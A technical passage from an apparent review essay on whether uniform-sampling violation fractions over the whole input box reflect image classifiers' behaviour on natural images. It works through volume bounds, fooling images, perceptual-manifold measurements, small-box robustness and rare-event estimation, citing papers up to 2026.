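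The second premise also includes a margin. Suppose every value in every image may move by up to two levels in either direction, a change that is hard to see. Each value then has at most five options, so each image has at most $5^{3072}$ variants, and the bound grows by that factor. The bound becomes about $10^{-2939}$ at 2.5 bits per value, about $10^{-3078}$ at 2.35 bits, and about $10^{-442}$ at the cautious cutoff of 5.2 bits.

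If the margin is wide enough, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. At 2.35 bits per value, this first happens at a margin of 25 levels, about a tenth of the brightness range. With the 5.2-bit cutoff, it happens at three levels. The calculation counts an image once for every natural image near it, so a bound above 1 doesn't mean that the images within that margin of a natural one fill the box.

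### The volume of a tube

The second calculation starts from the manifold. A thin wire has a volume of roughly its length times the area of its cross-section. The same reasoning applies to a tube of radius $r$ around a $k$-dimensional manifold $M$ in $n$-dimensional space, except that the cross-section is now a ball with $n-k$ dimensions. Ignoring curvature,

$$\mathrm{vol}(\text{tube})\approx \mathrm{vol}_k(M)\cdot\frac{\pi^{(n-k)/2}}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n-k}{2}+1\right)}\,r^{\,n-k},$$

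where $\mathrm{vol}_k(M)$ is the manifold's own volume (a length if $k=1$, an area if $k=2$) and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For the two-pixel camera, the arc has length 0.785 and the cross-section is a segment of length 0.01. Their product is the 0.8% found earlier.

For MNIST, $n$ is 784 and the highest maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension was 13. The tube's radius depends on how much alteration the margin should allow. Uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 has a typical size of $0.3/\sqrt3\approx 0.173$ per pixel, which over 784 pixels gives a distance of $0.173\cdot 28\approx 4.85$. The tube's cross-section is a ball in 771 dimensions. At radius 1 its volume would be about $10^{-640}$, and a radius of 4.85 multiplies that by $4.85^{771}\approx 10^{529}$, so the tube's volume is about $10^{-111}$ times the manifold's own volume.

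The manifold's volume is unknown, but it would have to be enormous to make up for that factor. No two points in the box are more than 28 apart, so a flat 13-dimensional sheet inside it has a volume below $10^{15}$. A tube around such a sheet fills at most about $10^{-96}$ of the box. The real share is probably smaller, because most pixels in a digit image are black, and about half the noise on a black pixel would push its value below 0, outside the box.

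This figure is much more sensitive to its assumptions than the code-length count. With $k=85$, roughly the highest of the disputed estimates for the digit 1, the corresponding limit for a flat sheet is about $10^{-19}$. The radius matters even more. Dube shows that widening a ball by a fraction $\alpha$ of its radius multiplies its volume by $(1+\alpha)^n$, and the tube's 771-dimensional cross-section grows the same way. Increasing the radius from 4.85 to 6.75, which corresponds to noise of about 0.42 per pixel, raises the factor from $10^{-111}$ to 1. Whether the tube is thin therefore depends heavily on how much noise an image can have and still count as nearly natural.

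### What curvature changes

Hermann Weyl found the exact volume of a tube around a curved manifold in 1939. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, give his formula in full:

$$\mathrm{vol}(\text{tube})=\frac{(\pi r^2)^{(n-k)/2}}{\left(\frac{n-k}{2}\right)!}\left(k_0+\frac{r^2k_2}{n-k+2}+\frac{r^4k_4}{(n-k+2)(n-k+4)}+\dots\right).$$

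Here $k_0$ is the manifold's own volume, so the first term is the flat approximation. *Detecting intrinsic global geometry of an obstacle via the layered scattering* (2021) explains that the next coefficient, $k_2$, is half the integral of the scalar curvature. Scalar curvature measures how the volume of a small ball inside the manifold differs from that of a ball of the same radius in flat space.

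These corrections are small for a gently curved manifold because the large codimension appears in every denominator. If the MNIST manifold were a 13-dimensional sphere with the same radius as the tube, 4.85, all the curvature terms together would add about 10% to the flat estimate, which is negligible compared with a factor of $10^{-111}$.

But *Convergence of the Reach for a Sequence of Gaussian-Embedded Manifolds* (2015) stresses that the formula holds only up to a radius called the reach. Within the reach, every point of the tube has a single nearest point on the manifold. Beyond it, parts of the tube overlap, and the formula may count the same region more than once. Nobody knows the reach of the set of handwritten digits, and 4.85 is a large distance in a box with a diagonal of 28. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (2012) derives a version that works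 for any radius but requires upper bounds on the manifold's total absolute curvature, which are also unknown for images.

A crumpled manifold could itself have a far larger volume than any flat sheet, and sharp bends could make the curvature terms large. The tube calculation therefore illustrates how codimension shrinks volume, but it does not prove that digits fill almost none of the box. The code-length count is a stronger argument for the second premise, at least for margins of a few levels, because folding a set of images cannot increase the number of images with short codes.

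### The consequence for the violation fraction

The violation fraction of the whole box is the weighted average $v=s\,v_{\text{nat}}+(1-s)\,v_{\text{rest}}$ of the fractions for natural images (with their margin) and for the rest. Subtracting $v_{\text{rest}}$ from both sides gives

$$v-v_{\text{rest}}=s\,(v_{\text{nat}}-v_{\text{rest}}).$$

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 in size and

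$$|v-v_{\text{rest}}|\le s.$$

With the cautious bound of $10^{-442}$ for CIFAR-10, the reported violation fraction and the fraction for unnatural images agree to at least 441 decimal places. Repairing every error the network makes on natural images would change the reported fraction by at most $10^{-442}$.

In the two-pixel camera example, a perfect classifier had a higher violation fraction than one that got every picture wrong. With images of realistic size, this reversal can be almost total. Suppose a company has a large classifier $g$ that labels natural images correctly, and the property to verify is that a replacement gives the same answer as $g$.

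A malicious engineer could build a replacement from $g$ and a density model. If the code length of an input is at most 5.2 bits per value, the replacement returns the answer of $g$. Otherwise, it returns the next class on the list. For this example, let the natural inputs be the images that meet this cutoff. The replacement agrees with $g$ on all of them. But these images make up at most $10^{-2589}$ of the format, and the replacement disagrees with $g$ on all the others, so its violation fraction is at least $1-10^{-2589}$.

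Swapping the two answers gives a second replacement, which returns the next class for images below the cutoff and the answer of $g$ for everything else. It is wrong about every natural input, but its violation fraction is at most $10^{-2589}$, so someone choosing between the two replacements by violation fraction would choose this one.

Neither network depends on the density model being good at recognising photographs, because the counting bound limits how many images fall below the cutoff even if the model is poor. An engineer could build either network by attaching a density model to a classifier, since density models are themselves built from neural networks.

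### Why more precision does not help

Taking more samples wouldn't help, because the estimate is already accurate. The number of samples needed for a given error doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Burfitt and colleagues use this fact to measure regions of image space by random sampling. They calculate that with 100,000 samples, the probability of an error of 0.01 or more is a few in a billion. For the first replacement network, 100,000 uniform samples would almost certainly all be violations, and the estimate of 100% would be correct to thousands of decimal places.

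Drawing more samples would give direct information about natural images only if at least one sample were a natural image. For $N$ samples, the probability of this is at most $N\cdot s$. With $s=10^{-442}$ and $N=10^{100}$, which is more samples than any computer could draw, the probability is at most $10^{-342}$.

Exact computation removes the sampling error but does not change the weights. Natural images contribute at most $s$ to the exact fraction, so they affect only digits far past the decimal point, where their contribution is mixed with the digits of $(1-s)\,v_{\text{rest}}$. To separate the two, the analyst would have to compute the unnatural part separately and just as precisely. Anyone who can describe the natural part well enough to do that can compute $v_{\text{nat}}$ directly and does not need the whole-box figure.

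### What trained networks might have in common

The two replacement networks treat natural and unnatural images in opposite ways because someone built in a switch. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such a switch, since it fits one set of weights to the training images and the network then uses the same weights on static. A network that has learned unstable features might fail more often on both kinds of input. Then $v_{\text{rest}}$ would rise and fall with $v_{\text{nat}}$ across trained networks, a correlation that the third premise rules out.

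Dube's reason for doubt is that training guarantees nothing in large regions that the training data do not cover. But there could still be a strong correlation in practice.

Burfitt and colleagues came close to a relevant test. They estimated the size of a network's decision boundary (the surface where its predicted class changes) in the whole box and in small boxes around training images. They then varied dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. For most of their convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. They left out the whole-box results because measurement noise made them less informative.

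That is a bad sign for whole-box measurements, but it doesn't test the correlation. The size of a boundary is not a violation fraction, and the method for finding the boundary works less well far from the data. The inequality $|v-v_{\text{rest}}|\le s$ doesn't help either, because it limits the distance between $v$ and $v_{\text{rest}}$ but not how $v_{\text{rest}}$ relates to $v_{\text{nat}}$. The third premise of the objection therefore needs evidence about how trained networks behave on the noise that fills the box.

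## What do networks do with the noise that fills the box?

A classifier has to give every image of static a label, and trained networks mostly use only some of the available classes. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 and mapped their labels on flat slices through image space, each passing through three chosen images. Slices through three photographs showed several regions with detailed borders, and two ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts gave the same label at about 84% of the points on these slices. Slices through static were nearly featureless. In the supplement's maps, a DenseNet labels all the static "bird" and a vision transformer labels it "frog" or "automobile".

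Somepalli and colleagues explain this with a theorem about smooth functions. Let $f$ be one output of the network, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\frac{L}{\sqrt n}\,\|x-y\|,$$

so that moving every pixel value by $\delta$ changes $f$ by at most $L\delta$. Then for a uniformly random image, $f$ lies within $t$ of its median over the box with probability at least

$$1-\frac{L\,e^{-2\pi n t^2/L^2}}{\pi t\sqrt n}.$$

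For 3,072 pixel values and $L=5$, all but about one static image in 8,000 are within 0.1 of the median. But the theorem gives much less for fragile networks. If an attacker can take a class from almost no confidence to almost full confidence by moving each value by 8/255, then $L$ is at least 32, and the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. So for ordinary networks the evidence is the maps, which cover only a few slices per network.

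If the pattern holds across the box, the violation fraction for a property about labels will often be close to 0 or 1. Suppose the property requires a network to agree with the DenseNet. The vision transformer would violate it on nearly the whole box, while a third network that happened to label static "bird" would almost never violate it. Neither result would depend on how well the networks classify photographs.

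### Confidence far from the data

Networks also attach a confidence to each label. They usually compute it with softmax, which turns the class scores $f_1,\dots,f_m$ into positive numbers $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$ that add up to 1. Ideally, confidence would be low on noise.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that networks can classify noise with very high confidence. They started from random images, randomly changed the pixels, and kept whichever image got the highest confidence for each class. For a network trained on MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, 20,000 rounds gave a median confidence of only 21.59%, although static reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Regular patterns got higher confidence from the ImageNet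 network, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Retraining the MNIST networks to put such images in a separate class didn't solve the problem, because a new search found new fooling images.

These experiments prove that fooling images exist, but a search for the highest confidence cannot show what share of the box they occupy.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident when almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a large enough number $\alpha$. A ReLU network combines linear maps with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so it divides $\mathbb{R}^n$ into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one of them as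 $\alpha$ grows. From then on, each class score changes linearly with $\alpha$ at its own rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit and its confidence tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

Hein and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't apply inside the box because it needs inputs that can grow without limit. They also tried the construction on their CIFAR-10 network, where they typically had to multiply uniform noise by 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they moved the results back into the box, 99.9% of them still had a confidence above 95%. But multiplying by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values above 1, so the returned images are mostly white with dark specks and look quite different from typical static.

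Their measurements on noise inside the box are more useful here. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels uniformly, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.825 on this noise, compared with 0.949 on test photographs. They then trained two more networks. The method they call CEDA fills half of each training batch with noise and trains the network to rate all classes as equally likely on it. ACET does the same for the worst image that a search finds near each noise image. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

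| Training | Test error | Confidence on photographs | On noise | On the worst image found near noise | On adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.87% | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CEDA | 8.87% | 0.946 | 0.100 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| ACET | 8.44% | 0.948 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.633 |

The first two rows bear on the third premise of the manifold objection, that behaviour on the rest of the box is a poor guide to behaviour on natural inputs. If the property is that confidence on noise must not exceed one half, an average confidence of 0.825 means that at least 65% of the noise images violate it. With ten classes, the highest confidence can never be below 0.1, so when the average is 0.100, at most about 0.1% of the images can violate the property. CEDA thus cut the violation fraction, weighted by this noise distribution, from at least 65% to at most about 0.1%, while the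 test error and the confidence on adversarial examples stayed the same.

Hein's noise is blurrier than uniform static, and CEDA trained on the same kind of noise used in the test. The experiment shows that a network's behaviour on noise can change while its behaviour on photographs stays the same, but not how the two vary among networks that weren't trained on noise.

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, extended Hein's proof to certificates of local robustness. They showed that inputs far enough out also have certifiably stable labels, because a whole neighbourhood of $\alpha x$ then lies in one region. Like Hein's, this proof applies only to inputs outside the box, so they tested traffic-sign networks on unrelated photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured how large a small box around each image could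 become before the verifier failed to certify it. For three networks trained on adversarial examples or random noise, a traffic sign had a larger certified box than a photograph in 55% to 60% of pairs. For a fourth network, trained to be unsure about unrelated photographs, this happened in only 19% of pairs. All four networks classified between 81% and 84% of the signs correctly.

### The perceptual manifold

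The most ambitious measurements far from the data are by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images in the box that the network assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^n : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform noise. They compute how each pixel value should change to raise the confidence in $c$ fastest, take a small step in that direction, and reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They repeat this until the confidence passes 0.9 and keep the result as one sample.

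They measure the dimension of a collection of samples with the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the variances of the samples along the principal axes of the collection. The ratio is

$$d_{PR}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2}.$$

If $k$ of the variances are equal and the others are zero, this measure equals $k$. If one variance is 100 and 99 others are 1, it equals $199^2/10{,}099\approx 3.9$, although the samples vary in 100 directions. So it counts the directions that carry a comparable share of the variance. The paper also uses the two-nearest-neighbour method, but treats its results for the network's sets as lower bounds because a million samples are too few.

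For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% test accuracy, the participation ratio of each class was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network's classes and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, while the ratio for photographs was about 20.

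Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios. The most robust had ratios of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable to a human, and these classes had ratios between 80 and 140. At 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample looked like noise.

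They found the same high dimensions in CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a piece of text. For a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom", the set of images with a similarity of at least 0.6 had a participation ratio above 135,000. A prompt of random letters gave a set of almost the same dimension, even though no photograph could match it, so the dimension probably has little to do with the variety of bedrooms.

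### From dimension to volume

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a standard network's set for each class "fills up nearly all of image space". This cannot be true of volume, which violation fractions measure, for every class. All ten classes of their standard network have a participation ratio of about 3,060, so the conclusion would apply to each of them. But no image can have more than 90% confidence in two classes at once, so the ten sets are disjoint and on average each fills at most a tenth of the box. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the average is at most a thousandth.

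The true share of the box that most classes occupy may be far smaller. If a network labels nearly all noise "bird", the other nine classes together occupy only the small remainder, whatever their participation ratios.

The definition of dimension also has a gap. A network's confidence varies continuously with the pixels, so any image inside the box with a confidence above 0.9 has a small ball of images around it that are also above 0.9. The perceptual manifold therefore has the full dimension of 3,072 for every network that reaches this confidence, including the most robust one. The 3,060 and the 250 must instead measure how the samples are spread. The participation ratio does not depend on the size of the spread. Shrinking every sample towards a grey image by a factor of 100 leaves the ratio unchanged but multiplies the volume of the set by $10^{-6144}$.

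Humans also still recognise a cat under a little noise. The figure of 10 describes only recorded photographs, not the noisy versions that people would still recognise. Comparing it with 3,060 shows that photographs vary in far fewer strong directions than the samples do, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison of two sets of recognised images.

CLIP gives the clearest example of a set with high dimension but low volume. The set has 135,000 dimensions, but it can contain almost no white noise images, because white noise typically has a similarity of about 0.25 to a prompt, far below the threshold of 0.6. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for a simple prompt, so the set presumably excludes nearly all ordinary photographs too.

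Salvatore and colleagues come closest to giving a volume when they model the standard network's set as an ellipsoid with axes between 6 and 30. If these lengths are measured from the centre, as in their derivation, the ellipsoid has a volume above $10^{200}$, while the box that contains the real set has a volume of 1. An ellipsoid in so many dimensions can extend far outside a box with the same spread, so this model can't be used to estimate what share of the box the set fills.

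The set's volume would have been easy to estimate directly. The search starts from uniform noise images, some of which may already have a confidence above 0.9, and the share that do is an unbiased estimate of the volume. The paper does not report this share.

### Do the samples inherit the spread of the noise?

The search stops as soon as the confidence passes 0.9. If it has moved each image only slightly, the samples will be almost as widely spread as the static they started from. A short calculation suggests that this happened in the standard networks. A set of $N$ images, each with $n$ independent pixel values of equal variance, has a participation ratio of about $n/(1+n/N)$. For a million images of pure static, that is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, very close to the reported figures of about 3,060 and above 130,000.

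The distances are consistent with this. For the highest-dimensional sets, the squared distance between the starting and final images was close to zero, whereas the average squared distance between two random static images is 512.

If the same search started from photographs instead, the samples should be spread about as photographs are, with a participation ratio nearer 10 than 3,060, even though the network and the set would be the same. The standard network had a robust accuracy of 0%, so changing each value by at most 8/255, a squared distance of about 3, is enough to change the label of practically any test image. Reaching 90% confidence in a chosen class may take a somewhat larger change, but two different photographs are usually much farther apart than that. Salvatore and colleagues ran the search from photographs, but they used those runs to compare distances and did not report the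 dimension of the samples.

This objection is weaker for the robust networks. In the sets with the lowest dimension, the squared distance was about 600, so the search had moved the images farther than the distance between two static images. The lower ratios can't simply come from the starting noise.

For standard networks, the remaining claim is that a short step from almost any static image leads to high confidence in any class. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that shares two authors, supports a similar claim starting from training images instead of noise. The researchers took a training image of one class, chose a random flat slice through it, and searched the slice for an image with 50% confidence in another class. Two flat surfaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least $n$, so if a slice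 of dimension $d$ is just large enough to meet the class region reliably, the region has an effective dimension of about $n-d$. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, slices with about 70 dimensions or fewer were enough, so every class region has an effective dimension above 3,000.

But this effective dimension also differs from volume, because it depends on how large the region appears from the starting image. A region can be easy to reach from everywhere and still occupy very little of the box, just as a thin sheet can block the view in many directions.

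### Does behaviour on static predict behaviour on photographs?

The 18 networks provide the best evidence against the third premise. Salvatore and colleagues started searches from static and from photographs of other things, and compared how far each had to go before the network classified the image as a truck. The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and the distance from photographs was consistently slightly smaller. So an engineer who tested only static could learn something about how easily small changes to a photograph fool the network.

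The correlation between robust accuracy and the participation ratio may partly restate this result. The closer static lies to a class region, the sooner the search stops and the more of the noise's spread the samples keep. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because standard networks often have a confidence above 95% on test photographs, while robust ones typically have only 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore selects images on which a robust network is unusually confident, which could lower the measured dimension or increase the distance. A threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison more convincing.

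Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation. Their networks with higher-dimensional class regions lost less accuracy when random noise or other common corruptions affected the test images. Class regions also had higher dimensions in wider networks and in networks trained on more data, and lower dimensions in networks trained on random labels. Averaging several networks, however, improved accuracy but reduced the dimension.

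The two results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of dimension and robustness in different groups of networks. Salvatore and colleagues used many networks trained to resist attacks, while Fort and colleagues mostly varied the ordinary training of a few designs. Still, the results make high dimension an unreliable warning sign, since it was associated with poor resistance to attacks in one study and good resistance to corruptions in the other.

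None of these quantities is a violation fraction. The distance from static to a class region describes how stable the network's answer is around a typical static image, but not whether that answer breaks a property. Two networks could both label all static "bird", with the other classes close to the static in the first network and very far from it in the second. On a property that forbids the label "bird" for static, both would have a violation fraction near 100%, even if only the second resisted attacks.

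Nobody seems to have measured how trained image classifiers' whole-box violation fractions correlate with their error rates on photographs. CEDA shows that a network's behavior on noise can change a lot while its test error stays the same. The 18 networks show that stability around static and stability around photographs can still go together when nobody trains on noise directly. On present evidence, the third premise is plausible but unproven for violation fractions, and too broad as a claim about everything a network does in the rest of the box.

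The missing experiment would take little compute. One could fix a property, such as a limit on confidence, and run each of the 18 networks on 100,000 uniform noise images. The main risk is that for most networks, the fraction of images that violate the property would be almost exactly 0 or 1, leaving too little variation to correlate with anything. Varying the confidence limit would help to separate the networks, but the result might then depend on which limit the analyst chose.

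## Does the objection also apply to a small box around one image?

Most robustness studies examine the small box around a correctly classified photograph, so they never sample static. For CIFAR-10, this box often lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon=8/255$, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. Every image in the box is the same photograph with a little noise added, so misclassifying any of them is a real mistake.

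The data manifold has zero volume in the small box too, so a uniform sample has no chance of landing exactly on it. But the objection's second premise concerns the manifold plus a margin of slightly altered images, and a margin of eight levels contains the whole small box. The natural share $s$ is then 1, and the formula $s\,v_{\text{nat}}+(1-s)\,v_{\text{rest}}$ reduces to $v_{\text{nat}}$. The objection therefore fails in its original form. A narrower objection still applies, because uniform samples cover very few of the ways a photograph can change.

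### How much of the noise runs along the manifold?

An error drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt3\approx 0.0181$. Over 3,072 values, these errors put a sample at a typical distance of $0.0181\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.0$ from the photograph, compared with 22.6 between two images of static. The samples therefore stay close to the photograph and hence to the manifold.

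Near the photograph, a flat surface of the same dimension $k$ approximates the manifold. Any noise vector splits into a part along this surface, which leads to other natural images, and a part perpendicular to it. Because the noise has the same variance in every direction, the part along the surface accounts for a fraction $k/n$ of its squared length on average. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, bound how far this fraction deviates from its average when the direction is random.

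Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for CIFAR-10 was 26 dimensions. The share is then $26/3072\approx 0.85\%$, which corresponds to a length of 0.09 along the manifold and almost exactly 1.0 off it. (The squares of the two lengths add up to the square of the total length.) A length of 0.09 spread over 3,072 values is less than half a brightness level per value, far too little to turn a dog's head in the image. The true dimension may well be higher, but even with 300 dimensions the share would be under 10%.

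Some natural changes do fit inside the box. Brightening the whole photograph by eight levels gives another natural image, at a corner of the box and a distance of 1.74 from the original. But in a uniform sample the errors at different pixels largely cancel, so the average brightness typically changes by only about a twelfth of a level. A sample as bright as the corner would be 96 standard deviations from the mean. The small-box fraction therefore measures tolerance of fine noise and is almost unaffected by how the network responds to changes in content or lighting.

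### A flat decision boundary

The fraction can also be tiny when an adversarial example is close by. Suppose that the decision boundary near the photograph is flat and lies at distance $a$. Let $w$ be the direction of the shortest path to it, scaled to length 1. A noise vector $\delta$ causes an error if it moves the image at least $a$ in that direction, that is, if

$$w_1\delta_1+w_2\delta_2+\dots+w_n\delta_n\ge a .$$

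The left side has mean zero and variance $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}(w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$. If $w$ is spread over many pixels, the sum has many small independent terms and is approximately normal, so

$$\text{violation fraction}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\sqrt3}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The number of pixels has dropped out.

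An attacker who knows $w$ does not depend on luck. If all entries of $w$ have the same size, changing every value by one brightness level in the right direction moves the image by 0.22. For $\varepsilon=8/255$ this gives:

| Distance to the boundary | Violation fraction | Change per value an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.09 levels |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.23 levels |
| 0.1 | $1.7\times10^{-8}$ | 0.46 levels |
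| 0.2 | $10^{-28}$ | 0.92 levels |

At a distance of 0.1, about 2 in 100 million uniform samples are errors, but an attacker still needs less than one of the eight levels the box allows.

### When the approximation fails

The normal approximation breaks down if the direction $w$ involves only a few pixels. If it involves just one, the box extends only 0.031 in that direction, so a boundary at distance 0.1 lies outside the box and the fraction is exactly zero. But for a flat boundary, the fraction can never be much above the formula's value. The exponential moments of a uniform variable are no larger than those of a normal variable with the same variance, so Chernoff's inequality limits the fraction to $e^{-3a^2/(2\varepsilon^2)}$ for every direction $w$. At distance 0.1, this limit is about 2 in 10 million.

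Curvature can make the flat-boundary formula even less accurate. Suppose the network is right only inside a ball of radius 0.5 around the photograph. Noise of length 1.0 practically always leaves this ball, so the misclassified fraction of the box is close to 100%, while the formula for a flat boundary at distance 0.5 gives less than $10^{-160}$. The formula can also overestimate the fraction, because a tiny pocket of errors at distance 0.1 contains adversarial examples but takes up far less of the box than a half-space at that distance would.

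Fawzi and colleagues studied how flat real boundaries are by letting an attacker change an image only along $m$ randomly chosen directions. If the boundary is flat, the smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. They proved that roughly the same holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For a single random direction, this condition is very strict. With $n = 3{,}072$, the proof applies only if the boundary bends no more than a sphere whose radius is over 600,000 times the distance to the boundary. At a distance of 0.1, that radius is over 60,000, while the box of all possible images has a diagonal of 55.

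Nobody has shown that trained networks meet this condition, but the prediction was close in tests on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It implied that attacks restricted to 1% of the dimensions would need changes ten times as long as unrestricted attacks, and the measured averages were 4% to 10% above that. For CIFAR-10, 1% of the dimensions is still about 31 directions, so these tests are weaker evidence about pure random noise.

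### Does error on noise reveal nearby adversarial examples?

If the boundary is roughly flat, an analyst can use the formula in reverse to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate on noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this with Gaussian noise. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per value causes errors at a rate $\mu$, a flat boundary lies at distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For CIFAR-10, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ implies an error at distance 0.23 from the original image, while the noisy images are about 5.54 away from it.

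One experiment compared, for each test image, the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, the two were related roughly as a flat boundary predicts, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noise. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The prediction is less reliable for a single image. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" implied that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack reached that label at 0.189, but an attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

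Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no assumption about the network. Earlier bounds of this kind, such as the one by Gilmer and colleagues for data on spheres, dealt with artificial data. If copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ are errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The result also applies to the small box, because the function $\varepsilon(2\Phi(z)-1)$, applied to each coordinate $z$ of standard Gaussian noise, produces uniform noise and multiplies distances by at most $0.8\varepsilon$. At least half of the copies with uniform noise therefore lie within $-0.8\,\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For $\varepsilon=8/255$ and a violation fraction of one in a million, this distance is 0.12.

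Although a substantial fraction guarantees that errors are close to the noisy copies, errors can also be close when the fraction is tiny, as the table for flat boundaries shows. A network can also resist attacks without tolerating noise well. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network that adversarial training had made robust to small changes. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat, since the network appears to have learned to apply a brightness threshold to each pixel.

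PROVERO's results are also consistent with a flat boundary. If the boundary is flat, the radius at which one uniform sample in a thousand is an error is proportional to the distance to the boundary, so a high correlation between the two is expected. The average correlation was 0.86, but for the gradient attack PGD it ranged from 0.58 to 0.98 between networks and averaged only 0.72 for the five ImageNet networks. Baluta and colleagues calculated each correlation from 25 images within one network, so it shows that uniform sampling can be used to identify which images are easier to attack. They recommend uniform sampling for comparing networks, but that would also require the ratio between the two radii to be similar across networks, which these correlations don't test.

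### Estimating very small fractions

Ordinary sampling is impractical for a fraction of $1.7\times10^{-8}$, because it would need about 60 million samples on average to produce a single error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid this with multi-level splitting. They draw, say, 10,000 uniform samples from the box and score each by how far the best wrong class is ahead of the right one (a negative number if the network is right). They keep the top tenth, copy them back up to 10,000, and move each copy at random without letting its score fall below the cutoff for that top tenth. They repeat this with higher cutoffs until the cutoff reaches zero. Each full round contributes a factor of one tenth, so a fraction of $1.7\times10^{-8}$ takes eight rounds.

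Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that a small collision-detection network was known to violate. Plain sampling missed the eight properties with the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples. Webb and colleagues treated estimates below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, as zero.

Even a fraction that small can leave counterexamples within an attacker's reach. For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, any flat boundary more than 0.41 from the image gives a smaller fraction, but an attacker can move up to 1.74 within the same box. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the fraction when the adversary is effective.

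More recent methods can use bounds instead of sampling. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem according to whether individual neurons are active, rather than splitting the input box. With enough splits, it can decide whether a ReLU network satisfies a property with at least a given probability, and it outperformed earlier methods on inputs with many dimensions. It still has to calculate the probability of each piece, which is easy for Gaussian noise but may require numerical integration or sampling for other distributions.

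### Where matters stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call the share of noisy copies that a network classifies correctly its probabilistic robustness. With uniform noise, this is one minus the small-box fraction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 networks on this measure and on resistance to attacks. These are three of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the noise columns cover only test images that the network classified correctly without noise:

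| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under noise, radius 8/255 | Correct under noise, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
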